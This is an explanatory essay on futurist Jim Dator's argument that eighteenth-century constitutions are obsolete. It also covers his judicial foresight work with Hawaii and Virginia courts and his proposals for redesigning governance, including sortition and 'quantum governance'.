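# Jim Dator on obsolete political institutions and redesigning governance for new technologies

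## Why does Jim Dator say eighteenth-century constitutions are out of date?

Jim Dator, a political scientist, futurist and professor emeritus at the University of Hawaii at Manoa, argues that constitutions written in the eighteenth century cannot govern societies that new technologies keep changing. He thinks people should design new systems of government instead of repairing the old ones. He directed the university's Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies and, according to Hawaii Business, founded it. He is also a former president of the World Futures Studies Federation. His recent books are *Mutative Media* (2015, with John Sweeney and Aubrey Yee), *Beyond Identities* (2022) and *Living Make-Belief* (2024). He worked for years with American courts, and Bell (2013), in *James A. Dator*, remembers him as a major speaker at a 1991 congress on judicial foresight in Honolulu. The center's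 *Publications* page lists his papers on governance from 1992 to 2012, including "Will America Ever Become a Democracy?"

Futures studies is the academic study of images of possible futures and of how people might act on them. Outsiders tend to expect predictions. In *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, Dator (2009) recalls that he too once assumed good data and sound models would reveal one true future. He then kept meeting forecasts that contradicted each other, such as automated abundance and exhausted resources, yet each made sense once he accepted its premises. So he began to collect images of the future from corporate plans, laws, science fiction, opinion polls and his own students.

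### How tools change societies

Dator pays most attention to emerging issues, which are possible developments still so small that few people know of them, and early enough to steer. He thinks most of these come from new technology, which is where his theory of social change starts. In *Futures studies as applied knowledge*, Dator (1996) writes that a new technology lets people do things they could not do before, or makes hard what used to be easy, and often alters their physical surroundings as well. People then behave in new ways, which strains their values because those values formed around older tools. In *Riding the Waves That Exist Now*, Dator sees a problem here for ethics, since people must judge a technology before they use it, but can judge it only by values that older technologies shaped.

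Enough changes of this kind add up to a different society. In *Living Make-Belief*, Dator (2024) divides human history into five kinds of society. For most of their time on Earth, people hunted and gathered. About 5,000 years ago, larger cities arose with ruling classes that lived off the farmers around them, and agricultural societies became the dominant kind. Industrial societies appeared in the eighteenth century. After the Second World War came the information society, in which most people produced words or served others instead of farming or working in factories. In *Welcoming Collapse to Create Better Futures*, Dator (2026) writes that the United States was the first to become one, by 1960. He dates the change to the next kind, the dream society, to around 2015. It relies on images, performance and stories more than on written fact. The name comes from a 1999 business book by Rolf Jensen.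 Dator and his student Seo Yongseok applied it to South Korea, whose government was promoting pop music and television drama as exports.

Dator argues that each society has its own ways of governing, and that no existing government suits a dream society because communication has changed. Printing supported ideas of truth, logic and reason, he says, but images that anyone can manipulate have since weakened them. A government that expects citizens to settle matters by written argument therefore struggles. Donald Trump is his leading example of a politician suited to these conditions, which he expects artificial intelligence to help prolong.

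Dator qualifies the scheme by saying that the sequence implies neither progress nor regress, that each label names only one major feature among many, and that environment, biology and chance drive change alongside technology. He also mentions the objection that real social change is too messy for any such set of categories, but replies only that the evidence makes his useful.

The scheme has done less well as a forecast. In a 1991 talk archived by Elon University, Dator said that societies based on genetic and molecular engineering would replace the information society early in the twenty-first century. In his later work, the dream society replaces it instead. The stages therefore look more like a way to classify the past than a way to predict what comes next. This does little to weaken the case against the US Constitution, which depends only on how much the country has changed since it was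 a farming society. It is a bigger problem for the narrower claim that government must now suit a dream society.

### What Dator holds against the US Constitution

Delegates drafted the Constitution in Philadelphia in 1787. It took effect in 1789, which Dator's preface gives as the year it was written. Smith, in *Constitution*, calls it an anomaly for its time. Political systems had mostly evolved, but these national leaders set out to plan one and write it down. Dator admires them for this and wants people to do it again. He calls this governance design, which means inventing a system of government from stated goals and assumptions rather than amending the existing one.

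Chapter 9 of *Living Make-Belief* therefore treats the framers as designers with nine problems to solve. The book's contents list gives no title for the seventh. The other eight appear below, each with the provision of the Constitution that most directly addresses it. These pairings are a guide to the document and do not come from Dator.

| | The framers' problem, according to Dator | What the Constitution provides |
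|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writing an undemocratic constitution that "the people" would accept | Direct popular election for the House of Representatives only |
| 2 | Getting the new states to accept a closer union | A national government with listed powers |
| 3 | Letting evil men rule evil men | Separate branches that check one another |
| 4 | Making unequal states equal | Two senators for every state, whatever its size |
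| 5 | Deciding who should be chief executive | A single president |
| 6 | Finding and choosing the "best man" | Electors, whom each state appoints |
| 8 | Keeping the document largely unchanged and undemocratic | The amendment rules of Article V |
| 9 | Getting an undemocratic constitution adopted | Approval by special conventions in nine of the thirteen states |

Dator grants that the framers' answers more or less sufficed at the time, but says they soon led to disasters and are "wildly dysfunctional now". In Chapter 10, he reviews a long list of other people's complaints about American government and their proposed remedies, and faults all of them for failing to see that the country needs a government fit for a dream society.

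The problems in the table are about power and the jealousy of the states, and hardly any concern machines. But technology is prominent in Dator's 2026 essay, where he conflates four charges that require different evidence.

Dator's charge that eighteenth-century constitutions were designed for slow travel and communication is the one that plainly depends on technology. He writes that the framers were planning for a tiny, scattered population of owners, farmers and slaves, with hand-powered presses and no operational steam engine. He is wrong about the engine, since steam pumps had been draining British mines for most of the century. But news still moved at the speed of a horse or a ship, and this shaped the design. George Mason, a Virginia delegate, opposed a popular vote for president, arguing that the country was too large for its people to judge the candidates. James Madison counted on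 distance as a safeguard. According to The Atlantic's *Why It Feels Like Everything Is Going Haywire* (2019), he presumed that divisive leaders might stir up unrest in one state but could not spread it to the others. Broadcasting and social media now let such leaders reach every state, so distance no longer provides that protection.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, bases much of a similar argument on this one point. He published a version in 2023 and returned to it in *Reimagining Democracy* (2025), on his blog Schneier on Security. He argues that people setting up a government with no inherited system would probably not choose today's. In his view, representative democracy was the best system people could invent with eighteenth-century technology, and representation was "a hack to get around technological limitations." A whole district could not travel to the capital, so it sent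 one person. Schneier's criticism is broader than Dator's because it applies to every elected legislature, and this part of his argument does not depend on a theory about the framers' motives.

The argument leaves out that Madison also valued representation because he believed a chosen body would refine public opinion before acting on it. Making voting easier doesn't address that reason. And if slow news used to let tempers cool, then now that distance no longer delays news, someone could just as well conclude that government needs new sources of delay as that it needs more direct participation.

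Dator's charge of mechanical thinking is that all modern constitutions "derive from a Newtonian worldview". They assume rational individuals, a clear line between observer and observed, and causes that lead directly to effects. He would instead build on uncertainty and interaction, an approach called quantum governance, which GOOD traces to political scientists and students at the University of Hawaii in the early 1980s. This charge rests on a change in physics, not on any invention since 1787. But a senate can work well or badly whatever physics its founders had read.

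The history is also doubtful. History News Network's *The Founders Were Wrong About Democracy* quotes Madison telling the convention, on June 26, 1787, that the mass of the people would be prone to "fickleness and passion". Dator himself says the framers worried about how evil men can rule evil men. People with such a low opinion of human nature did not base their design on citizens being reasonable. At most, they thought ambition was predictable enough to set one office against another, which is a mechanical idea about offices rather than citizens.

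Madison's speech is much better evidence for the charge that the framers meant to limit democracy. He feared that people living in hardship would "secretly sigh for a more equal distribution" of life's blessings, and he wanted "a necessary fence" against rash decisions. AEI's *The American Revolution and the Constitution*, which is more sympathetic to the framers, describes how the states set up strong legislatures and thorough majority rule after the war. This often ended in mob rule and sometimes in violence, so the framers feared disorder as well as excessive power. The two accounts disagree about whether the framers were right but largely agree about what they were doing. This charge doesn't involve technology, so if Dator is correct, the Constitution has had this fault from the start.

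How far the charge still holds depends on how democracy is defined. McWilliams, in *Democracy and the Citizen*, lists the changes that most Americans would point to, including votes for racial minorities, women and eighteen-year-olds and the direct election of senators. By the standard of one person, one vote, these changes have greatly weakened Madison's limits on popular power, and Dator understates them when he says the document has had only "a handful of significant modifications" since the Bill of Rights. But he uses a stricter definition, taken from the scholar F. Xavier Ruiz Collantes, in which all or most members of a community may take part in its decisions with equal influence. Electing senators falls far short of that. Dator suspects that thousands of years in egalitarian bands have left people with an inborn preference for this kind of democracy. Markwell, otherwise an interested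 reader of the book, is "deeply skeptical" in *Coda Pantheon* of his Edenic hunter-gatherers. The definition doesn't depend on that prehistory, however, and a reader who accepts it will find nearly every modern state undemocratic.

### How few people can block an amendment

Dator also says that the framers made the Constitution extremely hard to amend. Under Article V, Congress can propose an amendment by a two-thirds vote in each house. Two thirds of the states can also call for a convention to propose one, but they never have. Three quarters of the states, or 38 of 50, must then ratify an amendment, so any 13 can stop it by doing nothing.

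The 13 least populous states are Wyoming, Vermont, Alaska, North Dakota, South Dakota, Delaware, Montana, Rhode Island, Maine, New Hampshire, Hawaii, West Virginia and Idaho. In the 2020 census they had about 14.6 million residents between them, out of 330.8 million in the 50 states:

14.6 ÷ 330.8 ≈ 4.4 percent

When there were 13 states, an amendment needed ten of them, so four could block it. The four smallest held roughly 9 percent of the population in the 1790 census. The smallest share of the population that could block an amendment has since fallen by about half, although Article V has not changed.

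These are extreme cases. Vermont and Wyoming seldom agree, and in practice an amendment fails because each party holds far more than 13 states. The 38 least populous states, with only about 40 percent of the population, could also ratify an amendment that the 12 largest all opposed, if it first passed Congress.

Still, the US Constitution has been amended only 27 times in well over two centuries, and the first ten amendments came together in 1791. The last amendment that Congress proposed and the states ratified without a delay of generations gave eighteen-year-olds the vote in 1971. Kay (2019) writes in *Updating the Constitution* that only "the most improbable good luck" could have spared so old and so rarely amended a text from needing significant revision. *The Contradictions of James Madison and, Therefore, of American Constitutionalism*, in the California Law Review, acknowledges a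 few important structural amendments but finds institutions that were questionable in 1787 and have become more so.

Suffragists, campaigners against child labour and supporters of the New Deal all attacked Article V's voting rule for amendments, long before computers. Scheuerman's 2002 article *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* recounts these attacks and explains the link between technological change and outdated constitutions, which Dator mostly takes for granted. The drafters of a written constitution have to foresee conditions over an indefinite future. Inventions now follow each other faster, and occupations that once lasted for generations change within a single one, so the drafters' foresight becomes outdated sooner. On that reasoning, a fixed amendment rule does more harm as the pace of change rises, even if it was sensible when new.

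### The reply that the Constitution has adapted

The main objection to this argument is that Americans have changed their government enormously without using Article V. The framers would see "huge differences" between their handiwork and today's institutions and rights, according to Commonplace's *Still the Framers' Constitution*, and the more interesting changes came through interpretation. The Fourth Amendment, for example, protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches but doesn't mention telephones. In 1928 the Supreme Court held that tapping a line from outside a house was not a search. It reversed that ruling in 1967, and in 2018 it extended protection to records of where a mobile phone has been. Neither change required an amendment, although the first took 39 years.

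Congress meanwhile created agencies by ordinary law to oversee technologies the framers had never seen, one for railways in 1887 and another for broadcasting and telephones in 1934. Some of the Constitution's original mechanisms are also still useful. Commonplace credits checks and balances with making the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001, far more cautious than its early drafts.

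The Daily Signal's *No, the Constitution Isn't Outdated* (2016) argues more simply that the founders never meant the document to address every new development and expected later generations to face questions of their own. This answers the crude complaint that the Constitution doesn't mention modern life, but it is a weaker reply to Dator, who objects to the procedures through which those later generations must act.

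*Against Design* (2015), in the Arizona State Law Journal, raises a more awkward point for Dator. Framers cannot imagine all the situations in which people will apply their words, and judges who update those words cannot foresee what later lawmakers will build on the new reading. The article is about theories of interpretation, but Dator's designers would face the same difficulty. A constitution written for a dream society in the 2020s would start to go out of date at once, so much would depend on how easily people could revise it.

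Relying on interpretation to adapt a constitution also gives the public less say. Scheuerman argues that a fast-moving society favours the quicker and less democratic ways of changing a constitution, which undermines the ideal that fundamental reform should involve broad public participation and debate. Someone who answers Dator by pointing to the courts therefore concedes part of his complaint about democracy.

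The Supreme Court weakened the reply further in June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Since a 1984 case involving the oil company Chevron, judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. That let agencies extend old laws to new technology and change their reading when circumstances changed. Under *Loper Bright*, judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, and the majority treated that meaning as fixed when the law was enacted. When something arises that Congress never imagined, an agency can still offer its view, and a judge may find its expertise persuasive, but the judge no longer has to defer to it.

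The decision leaves the agencies in place and rests on an ordinary statute, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Earlier rulings that relied on the Chevron rule also stand. But the decision moves a good deal of everyday adaptation from agencies, which answer at least partly to an elected president, to judges with life tenure. Congress can explicitly give discretion back to agencies in the laws it writes. It would have to do this one subject at a time, but each law needs only the approval of Congress and the president, which is far easier to get than ratification by 38 states.

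## What happened when courts took up futures research?

Judges do much of the work of adapting American law to new technology, but they do it late because a court has to wait for someone to bring a case. Dator spent decades trying to help courts look further ahead through judicial foresight, which means using futures research to plan for changes in society, law and technology. It mostly concerns how to run a court system, and only indirectly how to decide cases.

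Courts are an unlikely place for futures research. Bezold (1991), in *On Futures Thinking and the Courts*, notes that legal training teaches people to apply the past to the present, that speculation cannot satisfy the rules of evidence, and that legislative sessions keep court priorities on a cycle of a year or two. Dator nevertheless told conferences in 1990 and 1991 that judges could be society's real agents of change. Sohail Inayatullah, a political scientist who worked as a futurist in the Hawaii courts' planning office, explains the reasoning in several accounts of the programme there. Legislators rarely look past the next election, whereas judges with long terms can think decades ahead. He admits that this does not apply to the many state judges who must win elections themselves.

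Dator also had a practical opportunity to work with the courts. Hawaii's legislature had established the Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies in 1971, and a year later the state's courts brought lawyers and futurists together at a citizens' conference on the administration of justice.

### Emerging issues analysis, with robots as the example

Dator learned his main method, emerging issues analysis, from a 1977 essay by the American forecaster Graham Molitor. It assumes that most issues grow along an S-shaped curve, which the Hawaii Judiciary drew in its 1981 handbook *Comprehensive Planning in the Hawaii Judiciary*. An issue begins as a few scattered events, usually among eccentric or inventive people. The events multiply until anyone can plot a trend, and then the growth levels off. By that time, most of the benefit and damage has happened and officials are managing a crisis. Emerging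 issues are those still at the start of the curve, when they are easiest to steer.

The work starts with scanning. Under the handbook's plan, graduate interns from the university would read across many fields and collect anything new, dormant or unprecedented that might cause large social changes. The handbook borrows some prompts from the futurist Theodore Gordon. A scanner can look for findings that do not fit a field's accepted beliefs, ask what ought to happen, or list everything that could happen.

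In *Technology, Culture and Law in the 21st Century*, two of the courts' planners, McNally and Inayatullah, used such a search to explore whether robots would one day have legal rights. Their early signs included an industrial robot that had crushed a machinist to death in Michigan, Japanese companies that paid union dues for their robots, and people who became emotionally involved with ELIZA, a 1960s computer program that parodied a therapist. Some of the signs were poor, such as their expectation that computers made from living bacteria would arrive in the early 1990s.

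Next, court staff judge how likely each item is and how much it would matter, and choose a few for closer study. As the handbook acknowledges, this step tends to discard what the scan was meant to find, because the developments that most surprise people are the ones they would have rated improbable. McNally and Inayatullah kept working on robots despite what they called "constant ridicule", and argued that there was a "strong possibility" of robot rights within 25 to 50 years.

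To work out the possible effects on courts, they asked who would pay when a robot hurt someone, using legal categories from the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig. If a robot is a product, its maker, importer, seller and repairer may all be liable. If judges treat it like a dangerous animal, they already credit it with something like a will of its own. If it is an agent, the person it acts for is responsible, because an agent does not need any legal capacity. Giving robots rights would be a much bigger step. Under a test from the legal scholar Christopher Stone, a robot would have rights only if it could bring a case itself, the court had to take account of injury to it, and any award went to its benefit.

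The researchers then have to present the issue to decision-makers, which in this case went badly. Inayatullah recalls in *The Rights of Your Robots* (1998) that people mocked this article more than anything else he had written. Colleagues in Pakistan pointed out that they did not yet have human rights. He replied that he and McNally had mainly wanted to show that rights come from legal convention, not nature. Dator answers such mockery with the maxim that any useful statement about the future should appear ridiculous. This is a fair warning against dismissing ideas too quickly, but a court administrator can't use it to tell useful ridiculous ideas from useless ones.

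The last step is to draw up alternative futures, so that a court can ask how it would cope in each. McNally and Inayatullah suggested a chart with one axis running from living flesh to pure machine and another from no rights to full human rights. Scenarios could then trace different paths across it. The two also imagined that judges would first use computers to find precedents, and that computers would later decide most cases, leaving judges mainly to hear appeals.

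The journal *Futures* published the article in 1988 as *The rights of robots*, so its forecast covers 2013 to 2038. So far no robot meets Stone's test. Florida has given delivery robots a pedestrian's rights and duties on sidewalks since 2017, but those robots cannot sue. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that bar legal personhood for artificial intelligence. Both laws also bar it for animals and parts of the natural world, which McNally and Inayatullah had hoped would gain rights too.

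They did better at spotting questions. They quoted a lawyer's remark that copyright law, which measures protection by the author's lifetime, does not suit a computer and might need to change. In March 2025, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the federal appeals court in Washington cited the same lifetime-based term as one reason only a human can be an author. The researchers had found a real legal problem almost forty years earlier, although the court resolved it by ruling out computers as authors rather than adapting the law to them.

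There is little sign that the Hawaii article influenced how lawyers came to think about AI rights. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, counted 82 citations of the article, against 628 for a 1992 law review essay by Lawrence Solum on whether an artificial intelligence could become a legal person. Solum did not cite the Hawaii article. The judiciary gave the researchers time to do the work, but they noted that the judiciary did not necessarily share their views.

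### The Hawaii programme

After the conferences of the 1970s, the Hawaii courts first set up a planning process built around solving problems. Inayatullah (1992), in *Linking the Present and the Future in Judicial Bureaucracies*, recalls that this led everyone to think more short-term. People ended up arguing about parking in planning meetings where they should have discussed the purpose of courts.

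Court leaders were unhappy with this and started a comprehensive planning project in 1979 to examine what the courts were for. Futures research grew out of this project, and the judiciary retained Dator to develop it. His students wrote reports on the future of law. Lester Cingcade, the courts' administrative director, wanted planners to follow the main social trends and also to catch "transformational events" (Cingcade, 1983, *Future of the Judiciary*) that might change the trends or upset the courts' way of working. Besides robot rights, the researchers asked lawyers and administrators to consider Hawaii's secession from the United States, a national constitutional convention that ran out of control, and how natural brain drugs might affect sentencing.

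Then power shifted inside the courts, and the new priorities favoured trends over distant possibilities. The researchers now studied the future of attorneys, families and particular regions of Hawaii, and asked whether the courts would have enough resources if caseloads kept growing. Administrators valued this work because it helped them justify their budgets, and it made the programme more secure. But caseload forecasts belong in the middle of the S-curve, which any competent planning office would already be studying, so the programme survived by giving up much of what made it unusual. Inayatullah (1984), in *Futures and the organization*, already described it as an experiment with both successes and failures.

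Stranger subjects later returned in *Justice Horizons*, a review that covered genetic engineering, the future of mediation, and what virtual reality might do to prisons and judging. In 1989 the chief justice proposed a public congress on the future of the courts. A national conference in San Antonio in May 1990 gave the idea more legitimacy. The American Judicature Society, a court-reform group, sponsored the conference with the State Justice Institute, a national funding body. Participants drew up several alternative futures, including ones with courts that carried on as before, global courts, green courts and high-technology courts.

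Hawaii held its Judicial Foresight Congress from 6 to 8 January 1991. Inayatullah (1991), in *Judicial foresight in the Hawaii judiciary*, described its process and results, partly to help others run such meetings. Judges, lawyers and members of the public heard talks on subjects from demographics to the world economy. In small groups they discussed predictions, wrote scenarios of possible and preferred courts, and recommended changes to laws and structures. They asked for more mediation, more outreach by judges, and ways of settling disputes that suited Hawaii's different cultures. The recommendations went to a Foresight Commission, and Inayatullah worried that the commission might produce only a glossy volume of proceedings.

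Inayatullah's 1992 account is the most useful evidence about the programme because he blames his own profession first. He says that futurists handed out forecasts in the hope of raising awareness, knew little about money or power, and wrote in the language of social science. They offered several futures to managers who wanted one future and a plan. They also failed to turn their scenarios into court rules, laws or written policies, so the work is unlikely to have led to any rulings. He doubts that information about the future changes decisions much, since officials often decide for reasons of power, tradition or fear. He also admits that nobody can measure a rise in "future awareness", which was the programme's main goal.

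He thought the 1991 congress had corrected many of these faults, because the chief justice had ordered it and administrators had helped to plan it. But he was an employee who had spoken at the event, and he made this judgement only a year or so later. In October 2011, an order set up a new committee to plan ahead to 2020. The Hawaii Judiciary arranged the committee's final report under headings such as access to justice, timely resolution of cases, public trust and disaster preparedness. The judiciary was still planning for the long term, but these headings describe duties and problems that any court already has.

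### Virginia and the other states

Futures research more plausibly produced results in Virginia. Dator wrote a paper in 1987 for the Commission on the Future of Virginia's Judicial System, which reported in 1989. According to the Virginia Judicial System's *Comprehensive Planning Activities*, the courts then adopted a mission statement, which they still use, committing them to an "independent, accessible, responsive forum" for resolving disputes.

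Virginia also linked its forecasts to decisions, which Hawaii had not done. Between 1995 and 2005 it produced environmental scans, which are regular surveys of outside trends that might affect an organisation. The Virginia Judicial System's plan for 2002 to 2004 set out a cycle in which a futures commission would meet once a decade while scanning went on continuously. Planners combined the findings with the views of judges, clerks and people who used the courts, then sent proposals to the Judicial Council, the courts' policy-making body. In October 2001 the council approved 132 specific tasks, and someone was responsible for carrying them out.

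A second commission followed in 2005. The chief justice asked more than 100 lawyers, educators and business people to look 10 to 15 years ahead, according to William & Mary Law School's *Members of Law Faculty to Serve on Judicial Futures Commission*. The Commission on Virginia Courts in the 21st Century arranged its recommendations under the vision statements that the first commission had written.

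The Virginia Judicial System reports that the courts carried out most of the first commission's recommendations over the following twenty years. Examples include computer access to court records and time standards, which set targets for how quickly courts should finish cases. But the American Bar Association had endorsed time standards in 1984, before the commission existed, and courts across the country put their records online once the technology was cheap. The commission may have made Virginia act sooner or more consistently. Testing this would require comparing Virginia with similar states that had no commission, and nobody appears to have made such a comparison there or anywhere else.

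By 1992, nine state court systems were doing this kind of long-range planning or had finished a project, according to *Judging the Future* (Fuller and Boersema, 1992). Colorado, California, Massachusetts, Maine and Georgia had projects under way. Virginia, Arizona and Utah had completed theirs, and Hawaii had made the work permanent. Dator's center helped write a guidebook for the movement in 1991, and Dator and Sharon Rodgers prepared seven scenarios of state courts in 2020. Colorado's project lasted eighteen months, involved more than eighty people in four task forces, and used money from the State Justice Institute and the state legislature.

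Fuller and Boersema worked on that project, and their article shows how trend forecasts can go wrong. They expected a widening gap in job skills to increase poverty and crime, which would affect criminal courts more than civil ones. But the national rate of violent crime peaked in 1991 and fell by about half over the next 25 years. Dator insists on considering several alternative futures, which is meant to protect planners from this kind of mistake, but it works only if someone takes the less likely futures seriously when budgets are set.

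### The teleworking forecast and remote hearings

Dator's best-known forecast about courts looks much more successful. He wrote a concept paper called "Teleworking Justice" in 1992 and developed the idea in a 1993 article, which the Elon/Pew Predictions Database quotes. He imagined a "globally-linked teleworking virtual judiciary" with the judge on the beach at Waikiki, the defendant at home in Auckland, the defence lawyer in Beijing and some of the witnesses on the Moon.

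In 2020 the pandemic closed courthouses, and judges moved hearings to video and telephone within weeks. In the National Center for State Courts' *Imagining the Courts of Tomorrow*, Texas chief justice Nathan Hecht calls remote proceedings "a blockbuster." The UK Supreme Court also heard cases by video, and *The Future of Courts*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, uses it as a case study of what remote courts achieved. Many state courts have kept remote hearings for short or routine matters, and their staff telework too. In April 2025 the National Center for State Courts (2025) listed a hybrid work model in Massachusetts and telework policies for court employees in North Carolina and North Dakota.

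Dator was right that people would attend court from different places through a screen. The global part of his prediction has mostly not happened, because law still depends on territory. An Ohio judge's authority comes from Ohio, wherever the lawyers are. Criminal defendants' constitutional right to confront the witnesses against them also limits remote hearings, and the emergency law that let federal courts hold many criminal hearings by video lapsed in May 2023. Some people have poor internet connections, and some lawyers worry that judges feel less sympathy for people who appear by video.

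Dator presented teleworking as one of four alternative futures, without giving probabilities, so it is hard to judge as a prediction. *Beyond Woolf* (Widdison, 1997) also described a virtual court house for the next quarter of a century, to 2022. A more useful test is whether the forecast helped any court prepare. Texas was not among the nine states with futures projects in 1992, yet its judges had held about a million remote hearings by early 2021. Courts there managed the change because video software was already cheap and they had no choice.

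### Foresight in courts today

Some of this work continues. The National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises court systems, runs a foresight project called Just Horizons. The Virginia Judicial System lists Just Horizons and Dator's old organisation, the World Futures Studies Federation, among the sources it consults on the future. Virginia is now preparing another strategic plan, which it expects to start carrying out around 2028.

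On artificial intelligence, though, courts have mostly written rules for tools that people were already using. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, which took effect in January 2025, allows lawyers, judges and court staff to use AI and keeps judges responsible for their decisions whatever technology they use. California's Judicial Council then required every court in the state that permits generative AI to adopt its own policy by mid-December 2025. Both came more than two years after the release of ChatGPT, when the issue was already well up the S-curve. McNally and Inayatullah asked in 1988 what would be left for trial judges to do once computers could decide cases.

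## What would Dator put in place of existing governments?

Dator's teaching went much further than futures research in the courts, which left the rest of American government unchanged. For more than 40 years at the University of Hawaii, he ran a course in which students designed political systems. The university's *Academic Offerings* include an undergraduate course called Political Design and Futuristics.

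Dator put his main idea in the title of a 1993 paper listed by the Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies, "Society as a Social Invention and You as a Social Inventor." The idea is that people invented their institutions, so they can replace them. The Institute for the Future (IFTF), a Californian research organisation that adapted the course, applies this to everything from governments to family dinners. But people also made languages and markets without planning them. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson pointed out in 1767 that many institutions result from human action but not from human design. A government made by people can still be too intricate for anyone to deliberately replace with something better.

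Jake Dunagan, who studied with Dator and now directs IFTF's Governance Futures Lab, explained the course's method to the podcaster Steve Fisher in *Futures of Democracy with Jake Dunagan*. Students first say what they value and what they think reality and human nature are like, then look for institutions that fit those answers, rather than starting with changes to the voting system. A student who thinks people are greedy for power may want offices that block one another, as the framers did, while one who thinks people mostly want to belong may rely on small groups. The exercise makes students state assumptions they would otherwise leave hidden, but it can't show whose assumptions are correct.

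### The four steps of governance design

In Chapter 13 of *Living Make-Belief*, Dator divides governance design into four steps:

1. **Choose the unit to govern.** This could be a town, a country or the planet. Dator spends about five pages on this step and only about one on the next two together. His own sketch is for a global society. In his 2026 essay, he calls the nation-state system a seventeenth-century solution to a European problem that suited few other places.
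2. **Consider which features of the future need governing.** The changes he describes in the essay include a disrupted climate, falling birth rates and intelligent machines that take over human work and decisions.
3. **Build on the latest science and technology.** The framers did this with the physics and printing presses of their day.
4. **State the society's values and goals.**

Dator has also tried designing governance for space settlements, in papers including "Space Settlements and New Forms of Governance" (1995) and "Designing Governance Systems for Mars" (2004). A Mars settlement is a convenient case because it would have no existing government to abolish. Even so, under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, countries keep jurisdiction over the spacecraft they register and the people aboard, and must supervise their private companies. Settlers would also depend on machines for air, and whoever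 controlled those machines would have great power under any constitution.

### What quantum governance would look like

For the third step, Dator turns to quantum physics. In Newton's physics, anyone who knows where objects are and what forces act on them can work out what will happen next. Quantum physics usually gives only the probability of each result. It also limits how precisely a particle's position and momentum can both be defined. The physicist Niels Bohr argued that a full account of light has to describe it as both a wave and a particle, although no single experiment fully shows both. He called this idea complementarity. Results also depend on how experimenters set up the measurement.

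Dator argues that human affairs are similar, in that chance and uncertainty are normal and interactions matter more than separate individuals. He gives rational choice and simple cause and effect only a marginal role. In his view, people act from emotion, habit, tradition, loyalty and fear, and governments should accept this instead of trying to change it. The table compares the government he outlines in his 2026 essay with present American practice.

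| | American practice | Quantum governance |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | A nation-state | A global network of "interacting intelligences" |
| Representation | Officials whom voters elect for fixed terms | People who serve for a time after random selection |
| Direct participation | Mainly voting | Volunteers who help set the agenda, decide, carry out decisions and oversee the results |
| Disagreement | A majority can win by a single vote | Mediation, without rule by very slim majorities |
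| Crime | Courts punish people who break the law | Government encourages preferred behaviour and mediates conflicts |

Random selection, or sortition, is the most specific of these proposals. Athens used it to fill its Council of 500. The main attraction of sortition is that a random group tends to resemble the population. If half the population are women, a random group of 100 will include between 40 and 60 women about 96 percent of the time. By contrast, women hold less than a third of the seats in the US House of Representatives. Campaign money also can't influence who is selected.

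Sortition is harder to reconcile with a government for the whole world. Suppose a world assembly had 500 members and drew new ones every year. There are roughly six billion adults, so a person's chance of serving during 60 years of adult life would be:

500 × 60 ÷ 6,000,000,000 = 1 in 200,000

Almost everyone would therefore have to take part through smaller assemblies or as volunteers. But people with spare time and strong opinions are more likely to volunteer, and those who took part continuously would gain more influence than those who took part occasionally. This conflicts with the definition of democracy that Dator borrows from Ruiz Collantes, under which everyone has equal influence. In a 1991 passage archived by Elon University, Dator also warned that new communication technologies might strengthen people who were already powerful, even with careful design by citizens. He asked whether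 to call this "quantum fascism".

Dator's wish to replace punishment with mediation continues his work with courts. In 1991 he wrote about ways to settle disputes that suited Hawaii's cultures, and a 2002 paper is titled "Real Men Don't Go to Court." Mediation can work well when two neighbours dispute a boundary and both want a settlement. But it is a poor way to deal with a violent husband who refuses to attend, and it may put his wife in more danger. In the 2026 essay, Dator does not explain what would happen to such a man. Some officials would still need the power to detain people, and the design would need rules to restrain those officials, which brings back the framers' problem of how evil men can rule evil men.

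In the book's preface, Dator says that after writing his own design, he asked Perplexity, an AI system that searches the web to answer questions, to write one too, and compared them. He says he used no other AI, though he jokes about the "semi-intelligence" of Google. The comparison came too late to shape his design, and agreement between the two would prove little, since Perplexity could draw on what Dator and his students had already published.

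### The Austin constitutional convention

IFTF modelled its Social Inventor's Toolkit on Dator's course and has used it with people outside the university. IFTF's *Social Invention from the ReConstitutional Convention to the Future of Democracy* (2023) describes a first convention in 2013, held in Palo Alto and at nine other sites around the world. Constitutional lawyers, artists, space scientists and civil servants took part.

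A smaller convention met in Austin, Texas, in October 2023, with money from the Tingari-Silverton Foundation. The organisers began with the question "what if women designed the next constitution?" and then widened the project into a trial of a more inclusive way to design one. They invited ten people of different ages, ethnicities and regions, including activists, students, film-makers and lawyers. They favoured no ideology beyond a basic commitment to democracy and to future generations. They settled Dator's first step in advance by choosing the United States as the unit.

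The participants first discussed what was wrong with government. One complaint was that it is "designed to frustrate", because people in power could get away with less if it worked better. They then named the values they wanted a constitution to put into practice. IFTF lists 26, including accountability, joy, stability, ancestral wisdom and "weird". Only justice and empathy came up twice.

Next, the organisers asked each participant for three adjectives to describe human nature. The answers included curious, complacent, tribal, compassionate, traumatised and easily distracted. Participants also described reality, for instance as "chaos with purpose" or "what we pay attention to". None of the seven descriptions IFTF published resembles the framers' view of reality as a machine. Finally, after looking at dozens of preambles from other countries, each participant wrote a preamble to a new American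 constitution.

IFTF's account of the event ends with these preambles and leaves the institutional designs to a second essay, so it covers the easier part of the work. A list of values can include both stability and "amendable systems," but anyone writing an amendment rule has to trade some of one for more of the other. Each participant also wrote a separate preamble, so nobody yet had to accept a sentence they disliked. At the 1787 Philadelphia convention, by contrast, delegates bargained for months, and only 39 of the 55 who attended signed the result.

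The event, which IFTF called a pilot, showed that a varied group can work through Dator's method. But the organisers picked ten people who already shared a commitment to democracy, so the results can't be generalised to Americans as a whole.

### Whether physics can guide institutions

Quantum physics is a theory of matter and doesn't explain how to choose a legislature. Karl Schroeder, a Canadian science fiction writer, accepts this in *Quantum Politics* (2025), an essay otherwise friendly to quantum ideas. He compares conservatives and liberals to the wave and particle descriptions of light because a society needs both. An election is then like a measurement, which brings out only one side at a time.

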